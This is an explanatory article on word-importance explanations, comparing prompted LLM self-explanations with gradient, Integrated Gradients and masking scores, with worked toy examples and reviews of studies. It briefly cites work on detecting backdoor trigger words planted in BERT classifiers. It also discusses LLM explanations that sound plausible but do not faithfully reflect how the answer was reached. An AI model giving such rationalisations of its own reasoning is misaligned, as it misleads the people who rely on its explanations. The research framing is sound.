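# Word importance in language models: explanations from prompted LLMs compared with gradient-based saliency

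## What does it mean for a word to matter to a prediction?

A word-importance explanation is an account of which words in a text led a language model to its output. One common way to get one is to compute a score for each word from the model's own calculations. Another is to ask a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, to name the words or give a one-sentence explanation.

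Take the one-line movie review "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", a test sentence from Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. Suppose a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative labels it negative. A heat map of its word scores, with darker shading for higher scores, comes out dark on "hate", paler on "interesting" and almost blank elsewhere. Suppose a chatbot also answers "negative" and adds that the word "hate" expresses strong dislike, which outweighs the mild praise for the plot. (Both outputs are invented.)

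The two explanations roughly agree here, as most readers would expect, because the text and label are the same and "hate" is the obvious word to pick. But agreement is not guaranteed. The program and the chatbot are different models, which may reach the same label in different ways. Even for a single model, "important" may mean different things in a heat map and in a sentence.

### The models and their parts

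Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A rare word like "lackadaisical" may become several tokens. Scores are therefore calculated per token, and researchers combine them when they want a score per word. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of often hundreds of numbers learned in training. The numbers for "hate" can shift by as little as a thousandth, which is impossible for the word itself, and some scoring methods depend on such small shifts.

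At the other end, a classifier produces one raw number per class, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

With a logit of 2 for "negative" and −1 for "positive", the probability of "negative" is about 0.95. The loss, usually $-\log p_c$, measures how badly the probabilities fit a given label $c$. Here it is about 0.05 if the label is "negative" and about 3.05 if the label is "positive". Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. An explanation can concern the logit, the probability or the loss, and researchers have not settled on one. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) uses the logit of the predicted class, while the heat maps of Li and colleagues show derivatives of the loss.

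The review-sorting program in the example is an encoder classifier, a model that takes in a whole text and outputs one score per class. BERT is the classic encoder. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that an encoder's representation of each token draws on the words both before and after it. According to *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), developers turn an encoder into a classifier by pre-training it on a large body of unlabelled text, adding a few layers on top of the last encoder layer, and fine-tuning it on labelled examples. These models typically have up to a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. An encoder classifier for reviews can output only "positive" or "negative", so any explanation of its choice has to come from outside the model.

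The chatbot is a generative model. It predicts the next token from the tokens so far, appends it, and repeats. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Classification is a special case in which the user asks for a label and the next token is one, such as "negative". Zhao and colleagues distinguish base models, which have only learned to continue text, from assistant models, which developers have tuned further on sample instructions and human feedback. Chatbots are assistant models, and when one explains its label, it generates the explanation token by token, the same way it generated the label.

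Computing gradients requires access to a model's weights (its parameters). Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but a closed model is available only through an interface that returns text, often without the token probabilities. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds of model. It reports gradient scores for three open models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, and also asks them which words mattered. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, which are closed, only asking was possible. All five models are generative, so gradients were unavailable for the GPT models because of the lack of access, not the type of model.

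### Sensitivity, removal and reasons

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) observe in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that so many competing methods exist because researchers have never agreed on what "attribution" means. Three meanings matter most for text.

A word can be important because small changes to it change the output. The gradient, which is the derivative of the output with respect to the word's embedding, measures this sensitivity. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) describes the resulting saliency map as picking out the words that need to change least to change the class score most.

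A prediction's sensitivity to a word is different from the word's contribution to it. Sensitivity is an amount of output per unit of input, while a contribution is an amount of output. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a geoscience paper, illustrates the difference with a toy function of two inputs, in effect $\sin x_1 + \cos x_2$, at the point where both inputs are zero. The derivative is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so by sensitivity only $x_1$ matters. Yet the output is 1, and all of it comes from $x_2$ through the cosine term. The geoscience paper treats sensitivity and contribution as equally valuable, but *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) calls plain gradients unsuitable for explaining how much a feature affected an individual prediction.

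Li and colleagues found this gap in a real model when they ran the review about the interesting plot through a simple recurrent network, an older design that processes a sentence word by word. The saliency scores were high for "the plot is interesting" and low for "I hate the movie". Yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. When they fed it only "though the plot is interesting", it confidently classified that as positive. So the network must have relied on the clause with the low scores. The researchers attribute the mismatch to the first derivative being only a rough approximation when the model is highly non-linear.

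In a different sense, a word is important if removing it changes the output. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from movie-review sentences one at a time and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability) of the correct label. A negative score means the model did better without the word. In a review saying that the best way to enjoy a film was to lower one's expectations, "best" scored −0.80 because it made the correct label less likely. The score measures a word's effect on the correct label. If the model gets a review wrong, the words that drove its answer are different from those that would have helped it, and a score for one is no guide to the other.

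Removing one word at a time can miss words that matter. Suppose a review calls a film "superb" and also "wonderful", and either word is enough for a positive label. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both look unimportant, although together they determine the label. Zhou and colleagues raise this problem for a logical OR of two inputs. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) makes a similar distinction between two popular methods. Occlusion, which removes or masks one feature at a time, better explains each feature in isolation. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a neutral baseline input to the real one, better captures the joint effect of several features. The same paper proves that, unless the model behaves linearly, none of the methods it compares can give scores that add up to the effect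 of removing a group of features for every possible group. For a non-linear model, a single score per word therefore cannot capture all the effects of removing words together.

In the remaining sense, a word is important if a person would cite it as a reason, whatever the model computes. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked people to highlight the words in a movie review that gave a reason to see the film or not to see it. Each pair of annotators gave the same label to 92% to 97% of the reviews, but they agreed much less on the reasons. The most sparing annotator marked about five passages per review, and the most thorough marked more than eleven. The thorough annotator marked 80% of the sparing one's passages, but the sparing one marked only 40% of the thorough one's. In a few cases, two annotators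 highlighted overlapping text to support opposite labels, such as a remark that a film comes together despite "its numerous flaws".

There is no single human answer to compare a model with, and models asked to name the important words also differ in their choices. In an example from Fayyaz and colleagues, the task is to decide whether two sentences contradict each other. One mentions five children playing soccer, and the other mentions ten children playing. The human annotation marks "five" and "ten". GPT-4 Turbo named "children" and "ten", while Llama 3 named "children" and "playing", which are common to both sentences.

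### Faithfulness and plausibility

Llama 3's choice looks like a bad explanation, which could mean that it is implausible or that it is unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. "Children" and "playing" are implausible grounds for a contradiction, but the explanation could still be faithful if the model reached its answer from those words.

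Zhou and colleagues offer a hypothetical case in which an explanation can have either property without the other. A model learns to detect cancer from X-rays taken at a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The cancer centre puts a small timestamp in the corner of its images, and the model learns to rely on it because most of the cancer cases come from there. An explanation that highlights the timestamp is faithful, but no doctor would accept it as a reason for the diagnosis. If the explanation highlighted a suspicious patch of tissue instead, it would be false but would convince the doctor, who would then trust a model that fails at any hospital without the timestamp. Text classifiers can similarly rely on quirks of grammar that happen to correlate with a label.

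Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case. Showing that explanations improve people's decisions does not establish that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights did not reflect the model's reasoning. In *ERASER*, a benchmark that includes movie reviews with human-marked evidence, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) use agreement with human annotation to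 measure plausibility, and point out that this agreement does not establish whether the model relied on the marked words.

The worry is greater for LLMs because they are good at writing fluent justifications. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, describe LLMs' explanations of their own answers as highly plausible and questionably faithful, and cite studies in which people found them persuasive even when the answer was wrong. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) partly blames training with human feedback, which may work against faithful explanations. This conjecture is reasonable, because people can reward an explanation for sounding right but can't see whether it describes how the model reached its answer.

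No record of a model's true reasons exists to check an explanation against. With an open model, a researcher can log every intermediate number, but turning billions of multiplications into a list of reasons is the very problem that explanation methods are supposed to solve. Human judges cannot provide the reasons either, since, as Jacovi and Goldberg remark, people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the words that an explanation names and checking whether the prediction changes. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), these tests rest on different assumptions, may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. Any explanation short enough to read also simplifies, so Jacovi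 and Goldberg want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and set of inputs, instead of seeking a yes-or-no verdict.

### From computed scores to self-explanations

When fine-tuned encoders were the standard tool, gradients were a natural source of explanations, since whoever had trained the classifier had its weights. Gradients are harder to use with prompted LLMs, because many are closed and gradient methods need a lot of compute at billions of parameters. Asking the model for an explanation takes only one more sentence in the prompt. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, measured how explanation methods shifted across about 2,000 papers on explaining language-processing models, which they sorted with the help of an LLM. Within natural language processing, the share of papers on word scores and similar attributions fell from about 45% in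 2017 to about 30% in 2024, while the share on explanations in ordinary language rose from about 10% to about 25%. The change was starker outside the field, where language explanations made up 48.7% of the 2023 and 2024 papers that used LLMs and 6.2% of those that did not.

According to Calderon and Reichart, the people who rely on explanations include developers looking for bugs, regulators, businesses that must show they do not discriminate, scientists, physicians and ordinary users. Non-developers show little interest in a model's internal parts and tend to choose whatever method is easy to apply, which is now often a prompt. They also find it hard to tell when a fluent explanation is untrue of the model. In a user study in Sun's thesis, however, people checking an AI system's verdicts on factual claims generally treated the underlying evidence, not the system's explanation, as their most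 reliable source.

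## How do gradients and loss become word scores?

Gradient-based scores use the same kind of calculation as training. In training, software calculates how a small change to each of the model's weights would change the loss. To explain a prediction, it keeps the weights fixed and calculates how a small change to each word's embedding would change the output. Turning those derivatives into a heat map requires several more choices, and each can change which word is darkest.

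### From text to one number per word

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025) give the calculation in *Unmasking Backdoors*, where they check BERT and two related encoder classifiers for trigger words planted by an attacker. The model turns the token embeddings $e_i$, each a list of 768 numbers in the standard version of BERT, into one logit per class. Das and colleagues differentiate the predicted class's logit with respect to every embedding. This gives each token a gradient vector as long as its embedding, and each entry is the rate at which the logit changes as the matching number in the embedding increases. One backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the embeddings, produces the vectors for all tokens.

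Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019), in *AllenNLP Interpret*, a software toolkit, differentiate the loss instead of the logit. They use the model's own prediction as the label, because they want to explain the answer the model gave, whether or not it was right. For a predicted class $y$, the gradient of the loss $L$ combines the gradients of all the logits:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} = \sum_c p_c \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial e_i} - \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial e_i}$$

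The gradient of the probability $p_y$ is the loss gradient multiplied by $-p_y$, which is the same number for every token, so ranking tokens by gradient size gives the same order for loss and probability. Ranking by the logit gradient can give a different order. For example, a word that raises all the logits equally may have a large logit gradient, but its loss gradient is zero because the probabilities don't change.

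A heat map needs one number per token, not several hundred. The gradient norm is the length of the vector,

$$\text{norm}_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial S}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_2$$

where $S$ is the chosen logit, probability or loss. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, prove what this length measures. If the embedding moves a small fixed distance, the norm is proportional to the largest change in $S$ that a move in any direction can cause. The direction with the largest effect need not lead towards another word.

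Wallace and colleagues apply the norm to BERT's original task of filling in blanks. In their example, someone rushed to the emergency room to see "her patient", and the person's role is left blank. BERT gave "nurse" a probability of 47.1% and "doctor" 10.0%, and the saliency map highlighted "her" and "emergency". This is useful evidence of a gender stereotype, but because a norm is never negative, the map alone does not show whether "her" made "nurse" more or less likely.

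Gradient times input keeps the sign. It multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products:

$$\text{GI}_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial e_i}$$

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) explains the idea by comparison with linear models, where people multiply a feature's coefficient by its value to find its contribution. A deep network has no fixed coefficients, so the gradient takes their place. This product estimates how much $S$ would fall if the word's embedding shrank to zero, assuming $S$ changes at a constant rate along the way.

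When $S$ is the loss, a word that supports the prediction gets a negative score because it makes the loss smaller. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) therefore negates each score, then divides it by the sum of the absolute scores in the text. The division makes heat maps easier to read, but it hides how strongly the model responded. A text in which every word has a tiny effect has the same total absolute score as one in which a single word decides the label.

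Finally, the researcher has to combine token scores into word scores. Suppose "lackadaisical" splits into three tokens that score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and another word is a single token that scores 0.3. Adding the token scores gives "lackadaisical" 0.6, which ranks it above the other word, but averaging them gives it 0.2, which ranks it below. Adding makes sense for signed scores whose total is meant to be meaningful, but with norms it favours words that split into many tokens. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) merge the tokens earlier by combining the model's internal representations of them, and analyse whole words from then on.

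### The phrase "not good"

A classifier small enough to work out by hand shows how the methods differ. Let $g$ be 1 if the word "good" is present and 0 if it is absent, and let $n$ do the same for "not". These two numbers play the part of the embeddings. The logit for "positive" is

$$z = 2g - 4gn$$

and the logit for "negative" is always 0. "Good" alone gives $z = 2$, "not" alone gives 0, and "not good" gives −2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.881 for "negative".

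The derivative of $z$ is $2 - 4n$ with respect to $g$ and $-4g$ with respect to $n$. For "not good", these derivatives equal −2 and −4. Both inputs equal 1, so gradient times input is also −2 for "good" and −4 for "not". The gradient norms are 2 for "good" and 4 for "not".

The negative score for "good" is correct for this model because, once "not" is there, adding "good" takes the phrase from neutral to negative. The scores add up to −6, while the logit is −2, because the term $-4gn$ contains both words and each word's score includes the full −4.

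Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, removes this double counting. It starts from a baseline input $e'$ that is supposed to carry no information, moves in a straight line to the real input $e$, and averages the gradient on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(e' + \alpha (e - e')\big)}{\partial e_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores then satisfy an identity called completeness:

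$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = S(e) - S(e')$$

For "not good", the baseline is the empty input. Both words are added gradually at the same rate, so $g = n = \alpha$ at each point of the path. The gradient for "good" is $2 - 4\alpha$, which falls steadily from 2 to −2 and averages 0. The gradient for "not" is $-4\alpha$, which averages −2. The scores are therefore 0 for "good" and −2 for "not". They add up to −2, the change in $z$ from the empty input to "not good".

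So the same model on the same phrase gives "good" either −2 or 0. The zero arises because the word's own praise and its part in the negation cancel out when both words arrive at the same rate, not because the model ignores "good". The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, shares out the total by adding the words one at a time and averaging each word's effect over the possible orders. Here it also gives 0 and −2, but the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while the Shapley method splits it equally. They call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

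The integral can't be solved by hand for a real network, so software approximates it by adding up the gradients at evenly spaced points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the right value. They advise checking the total against the completeness identity and adding points if it doesn't match closely. In their test on a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, "how many" received high scores for a numeric answer. The method also revealed that the model treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

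### Masking a word

Occlusion needs no derivatives. It runs the model on the full text $x$, runs it again on the text $x_{\setminus i}$ with word $i$ removed or masked, and takes the difference:

$$\text{occ}_i = S(x) - S(x_{\setminus i})$$

For "not good", $z$ is −2. Removing "good" changes it to 0 and removing "not" changes it to 2, so "good" scores −2 and "not" scores −4. These scores equal gradient times input only because $z$ changes at a constant rate when one word varies and the other stays fixed.

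Gradients and masking no longer agree when the scores are based on the loss. With "negative" as the label, the loss is $\log(1 + e^z)$, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is the probability of "positive", 0.119. Each gradient is multiplied by this probability, so it shrinks from −2 to −0.24 for "good" and from −4 to −0.48 for "not". Based on its gradient, masking "not" should raise the loss by about 0.48, but it raises the loss from 0.13 to 2.13, about four times as much.

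| Method at "not good" | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm of $z$ | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Gradient times input on $z$ | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Integrated Gradients on $z$, empty baseline | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Occlusion on $z$ | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Minus the loss gradient, times input | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Rise in the loss when the word is masked | 0.57 | 2.00 | 2.57 |

Masking can also measure the effect on all possible outputs at once. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, mask each token of a generative model's input and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original output probabilities $P$ and the new ones $P^{(i)}$:

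$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P \,\|\, P^{(i)}\big) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{P^{(i)}(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. In the toy classifier, which has two possible outputs, masking "good" gives a divergence of 0.33 and masking "not" gives 1.52. Like the gradient norm, the divergence measures the size of an effect but not its direction.

All masking scores need one extra run of the model per word, and they depend on what replaces the word. BERT learned a mask token in training, but many generative models have none. To hide words from Llama 3, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) used three hash signs in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, reasoning that people often obscure text that way and that the model should understand it. For Gemma, they used its token for unknown words.

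### Why the scores are unstable

Gradients fail where a model's output has levelled off, a problem known as saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If the input is the number of words of praise in the review that calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", it equals 2, where the function is flat, so the gradient and occlusion scores are zero for both words. Integrated Gradients also counts the gradients along the path from the empty review, where the function rises, and gives each word 0.5. A teaching notebook by Potts shows the same failure in code, using a toy model that outputs 0 for one example and 1 for another. Gradient times input scores the feature 0 in both, while Integrated Gradients scores it 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

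Loss gradients have a similar problem when the classifier is confident. If every number in the "not good" model were five times as large, $z$ would be −10 and the factor of 0.119 would drop to 0.000045. The loss gradients would be close to zero, even though masking "not" would raise the loss by 10. The factor is the same for both words, so their ranking stays the same, but raw scores from a confident prediction are not comparable with those from a less confident one.

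Pramanik and colleagues try to fix saturation by combining their masking score with second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes. They motivate this with a function of the form $\log(1 + e^t)$, the same form as the loss in the toy example. The example is unconvincing because far out on the flat part of this function, the second derivative is as close to zero as the first. Measuring it at the input therefore adds little to the masking score, which does capture the change in the function's value.

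It is less clear how much saturation matters in large models. Randl and colleagues argue that natural language is too ambiguous for a general-purpose model to fit perfectly, which should keep the gradients away from zero. They measured the lowest and highest gradients in each text and averaged them for each of two classification tasks. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the averages were −1.05 and 1.04 on food recall notices, and −0.64 and 0.58 on film reviews. For the smallest Gemma model, with 2 billion parameters, they were within 0.03 of zero. Randl and colleagues conclude that the larger models were not saturated. These extremes show that some tokens had a sizeable gradient, but an important token elsewhere in the text could still have had none.

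Integrated Gradients avoids the problem of flat regions but needs a baseline. For images, an all-black picture is a natural choice because it is a valid input that shows nothing. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting every embedding to zero. They acknowledge that this is not a valid text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero embedding represents a complete lack of importance. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that the formula multiplies by the distance from the baseline. With a zero baseline, an input close to zero therefore can't get a high score, whatever the model does with it. The paper also suggests that there may be no baseline good enough for all inputs.

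Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, lists other baselines for language models: padding tokens, mask tokens, the average embedding and random text. The choice of baseline changes the scores even in the toy model. If an "average" input with $g = n = 0.5$ replaces the empty one, the baseline logit is still 0, so the scores must still add up to −2. But "good" now gets −0.5 instead of 0, and "not" gets −1.5 instead of −2. Both sets of scores pass the completeness check, which can detect a badly approximated integral but not a badly chosen baseline.

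One solution is to train the model so that it has a suitable baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that learns by filling in masked tokens. Masked text is therefore a familiar input, and the model has learned to treat a masked position as holding no information. A model trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text has no such baseline. This approach helps people who are building a model, but not those who have to explain an existing one.

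Explanations can also disagree because they reduce a vector to one number in different ways. Suppose Integrated Gradients gives a word 3 on one coordinate of its embedding, −3 on another and 0 on the rest. The sum is 0 and the norm is about 4.2, so the word is either irrelevant or among the most important in the text, depending on which is used. Only the sum satisfies completeness. Wallace and colleagues nevertheless use the norm for all their saliency methods, including Integrated Gradients, and so do Liu and colleagues. Two heat maps labeled "Integrated Gradients" may therefore show different quantities.

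The path also passes through points that never occurred in the model's training. For example, the point halfway between the zero vector and the embedding of "hate" is not the embedding of any word. Liu and colleagues examined the gradients along this kind of path in a Llama 3.2 model. Near the baseline, the gradients were large and fell almost entirely on the first few tokens. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of these models to attend heavily to the start of a text regardless of its content. In the middle of the path, the highest gradients often fell on function words such as "and". Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along the whole path, so its scores include both effects. In their example, the model was predicting the word "liberal" as a description of someone's politics. The plain gradient norm highlighted "Columbia", but Integrated Gradients ranked the early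 tokens above it.

Liu and colleagues also compared the methods on six open models and two datasets. They set the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens to zero and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. Integrated Gradients clearly beat gradient times input in one of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, clearly lost in six and roughly tied in five. It also took about 20 times as much computation as a single gradient. Integrated Gradients may have done worse partly because the approximation was coarse. Liu and colleagues used 20 points on the path, while Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 100 and 1,000 for a translation model. More points would not help with the attention sinks, though, because the sinks lie on the path.

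Two methods keep the calculation closer to real text. Bau Lab describes a variant of Integrated Gradients that replaces the straight line with a path that stays close to the embeddings of actual words. SmoothGrad, which is included in Wallace and colleagues' toolkit, uses no path. Instead, it averages the gradient over many copies of the input, with a little random noise added to each embedding.

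### Open generative models

These formulas work on generative models as well as encoders, because they only need a number to differentiate, and a generative model computes a logit for every possible next token. If the prompt contains a review and asks for its sentiment, the researcher can take the logit of the token "negative" at the point where the answer begins and differentiate it with respect to the embeddings of the review. Randl and colleagues did this with gradient times input for Gemma and Llama 3, after telling the models to answer only with the label. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) also explains the next-token logit at each step of the output, using the word "Negative" as an example.

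A label can be longer than one token. The food-recall task of Randl and colleagues includes the category "foreign bodies", and the logit of its first token says little about the second word. *ABLE* (2026), which uses word scores to compare language models with one another, adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer option $o$, given the question $q$:

$$S = \sum_j \log P(o_j \mid q, o_1, \dots, o_{j-1})$$

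The gradient of the log-probability that the model writes the whole option gives one set of scores for the full answer. For a free-form answer with no fixed label, a researcher can calculate a separate heat map for each output token, or combine them. The top-scoring word can also depend on whether the target is the label's own score or its lead over the other label.

A single gradient is quick to compute if the model's weights are available. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds on a workstation graphics card, less than the 0.069 seconds the model took to read the text and make its prediction. They save time by calculating derivatives only for the embeddings, not for the model's weights.

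An encoder classifier's input contains little besides the review, but a generative model's prompt also contains instructions, and the gradient assigns scores to those too. If the prompt says to answer "negative" or "positive", those two words may well score higher than anything in the review, because the model copies its answer from them. A researcher interested only in the review can leave out the instructions' scores. With Integrated Gradients, the researcher can also keep the instructions in the baseline and gradually add only the review, so that the scores add up to how much the review changed the model's output.

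## How does a prompted model report which words mattered?

Gradients and masking produce word scores by a fixed calculation. A prompted model instead writes a self-explanation, which is an account of what drove its answer, when asked for one. The request determines the form of the explanation, and some forms are much easier than others to compare with word scores.

### Forms of request

Here are six ways to ask about the review "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The requests and replies are made up, but researchers have used similar ones.

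| Form | Request | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Score for every word | Score each word from −1 (towards negative) to 1 (towards positive). | I 0, hate −0.9, the 0, movie −0.1, though 0.1, the 0, plot 0.1, is 0, interesting 0.6 |
| Unranked list | Name the two words that mattered most, in any order. | interesting, hate |
| Ranked list | Name the two words that mattered most, the most important first. | hate, interesting |
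| Redaction | Replace the most important word with [REDACTED] and copy the rest. | I [REDACTED] the movie though the plot is interesting |
| Minimal edit | Change as little as possible so that the review becomes positive. | I love the movie though the plot is interesting |
| Free reasoning | Is this review positive or negative? Explain your answer. | Negative. The writer hates the movie, and an interesting plot doesn't make up for that. |

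Of the ways a prompted model can report word importance, a score for every word is most like a heat map. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to score every word and punctuation mark in film reviews to three decimal places. They worried that this unnatural format might make the scores less faithful, and noted that people can't produce such detailed scores either. So they also asked ChatGPT to list the most important words, about one for every five words in the review.

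A list of important words does not show whether each word counted for or against the prediction, and an unranked list does not show which word mattered most. A list also does not show where each word appears in the text. If a review contains both "a good cast" and "not good", the reply "good" could refer to either. A redaction keeps the positions because the model rewrites the text with gaps where the important words were.

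A counterfactual is a minimal edit that is supposed to reverse the model's answer. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) describe Llama 2 rejecting a CV for a senior software job. When they asked for an edit that would make it accept, it changed a biology degree to one in computer science. They then submitted the edited CV in a new chat, because in the old one the model might have accepted it only because their request was still in the context. An edit doesn't always identify an important word, though, since inserting "don't" before "hate" might reverse the label without replacing anything.

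Ordinary users see free reasoning more than any other form, but researchers have to extract the important words from it. Huang and colleagues show a reply in which ChatGPT called a review positive because of the phrases "gorgeously elaborate", "expanded vision" and "Middle-earth". To get word scores from this reply, a researcher must decide whether "gorgeously" and "elaborate" each get full credit. In the imaginary reply above, the researcher must also match "hates" to "hate".

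### Before or after the label

A model has to write either the explanation or the label first. Let $x$ be the review, $y$ the label and $E$ the explanation. In explain-then-predict, the model generates the explanation from the review, and then the label from both:

$$P(E, y \mid x) = P(E \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, E)$$

In predict-then-explain, the label comes first:

$$P(y, E \mid x) = P(y \mid x)\, P(E \mid x, y)$$

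An explanation written before the label can change the label. If the model starts by scoring "interesting" at 0.9 and "hate" at −0.2, it may become more likely to answer "positive". But the explanation need not decide the label, because the model can still use the review directly. Madsen and colleagues note that, in earlier experiments, the faithfulness of chain-of-thought reasoning varied with the model and the task.

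An explanation that the model writes after the label cannot have influenced that label, and it may be a rationalisation, because the model needs only the text and the label to write a convincing reason. Suppose a researcher changes the model's answer from "negative" to "positive" and then asks which word was decisive. The model might well name "interesting", although its own answer was "negative".

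Huang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 100 reviews, asking for the explanation either before or after the label. It labelled 92% correctly when asked for no explanation, 88% when it gave the word scores after the label and 85% when it gave them before. When it listed the top words instead, it got 83% with the list after the label and 80% with the list before. The three-review gap between the orders could easily be chance. If the fall from 92% to 88% is real, the instructions could have caused it, since they asked for the label and the scores together. The scores themselves could not have, because the model wrote them after the label.

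Other researchers ask for the explanation in a follow-up message, so asking for it doesn't change the label. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) and *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) both use this order. It also makes comparison with gradients simpler, because the explanation and the gradient both concern the label that the model wrote straight after the review. In explain-then-predict, the label also depends on the explanation, so the gradient has to be computed with the explanation in the input.

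### Where the reported numbers come from

When a prompted model scores a word in a review, for example by writing "hate: −0.9", it generates the number the same way it generates the word. Generating text only runs the model forwards, and gradients require a separate backward pass, so the model has no gradients to base the score on. The score also doesn't come from running the model again on the review without "hate" and measuring how the output changes.

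Suppose the model has written "hate: −0." and gives the next token a probability of 0.6 for "9", 0.3 for "8" and 0.1 for "7". Ordinary sampling then produces −0.8 in three replies out of ten. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls this randomness by dividing the logits before the softmax:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of −0.8 drops to about 0.2. At a temperature of zero, the software picks the most probable token, so the score is −0.9. The reply is then repeatable, but the probabilities are still for the next digit and don't measure how much "hate" affected the label. The model also generates each score with the earlier ones in its context, so the score for "interesting" may depend on the score for "hate".

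The scores in a self-explanation don't have to fit the label, because they have no constraint like the completeness identity that Integrated Gradients must satisfy. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, one reviewer wrote that it is never a good sign when a film's star spends the entire film in a coma. ChatGPT gave "good" 0.8, "sign" 0.6, "never" −0.5 and "coma" −0.7. Its scores for the whole sentence add up to 2.3, well on the positive side, yet it then labeled the review negative.

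The prompt also usually leaves the calculation to the model. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, study models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing, such as the same camera. They tell the model what a score represents but deliberately not how to calculate it. They argue that prescribing a method would test whether the model can follow a procedure, not whether the explanations it gives on its own are reliable. This is a sensible way to study the explanations users get, but a score of 0.8 then has no precise definition.

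### Self-knowledge and common knowledge

The reports could still carry information about the model. Madsen and colleagues point out that the same weights produce the label and the explanation, so the model could in principle access or simulate its own classification. If the model explains its label later in the same chat, it can also draw on the internal representations of the review that it used to choose the label.

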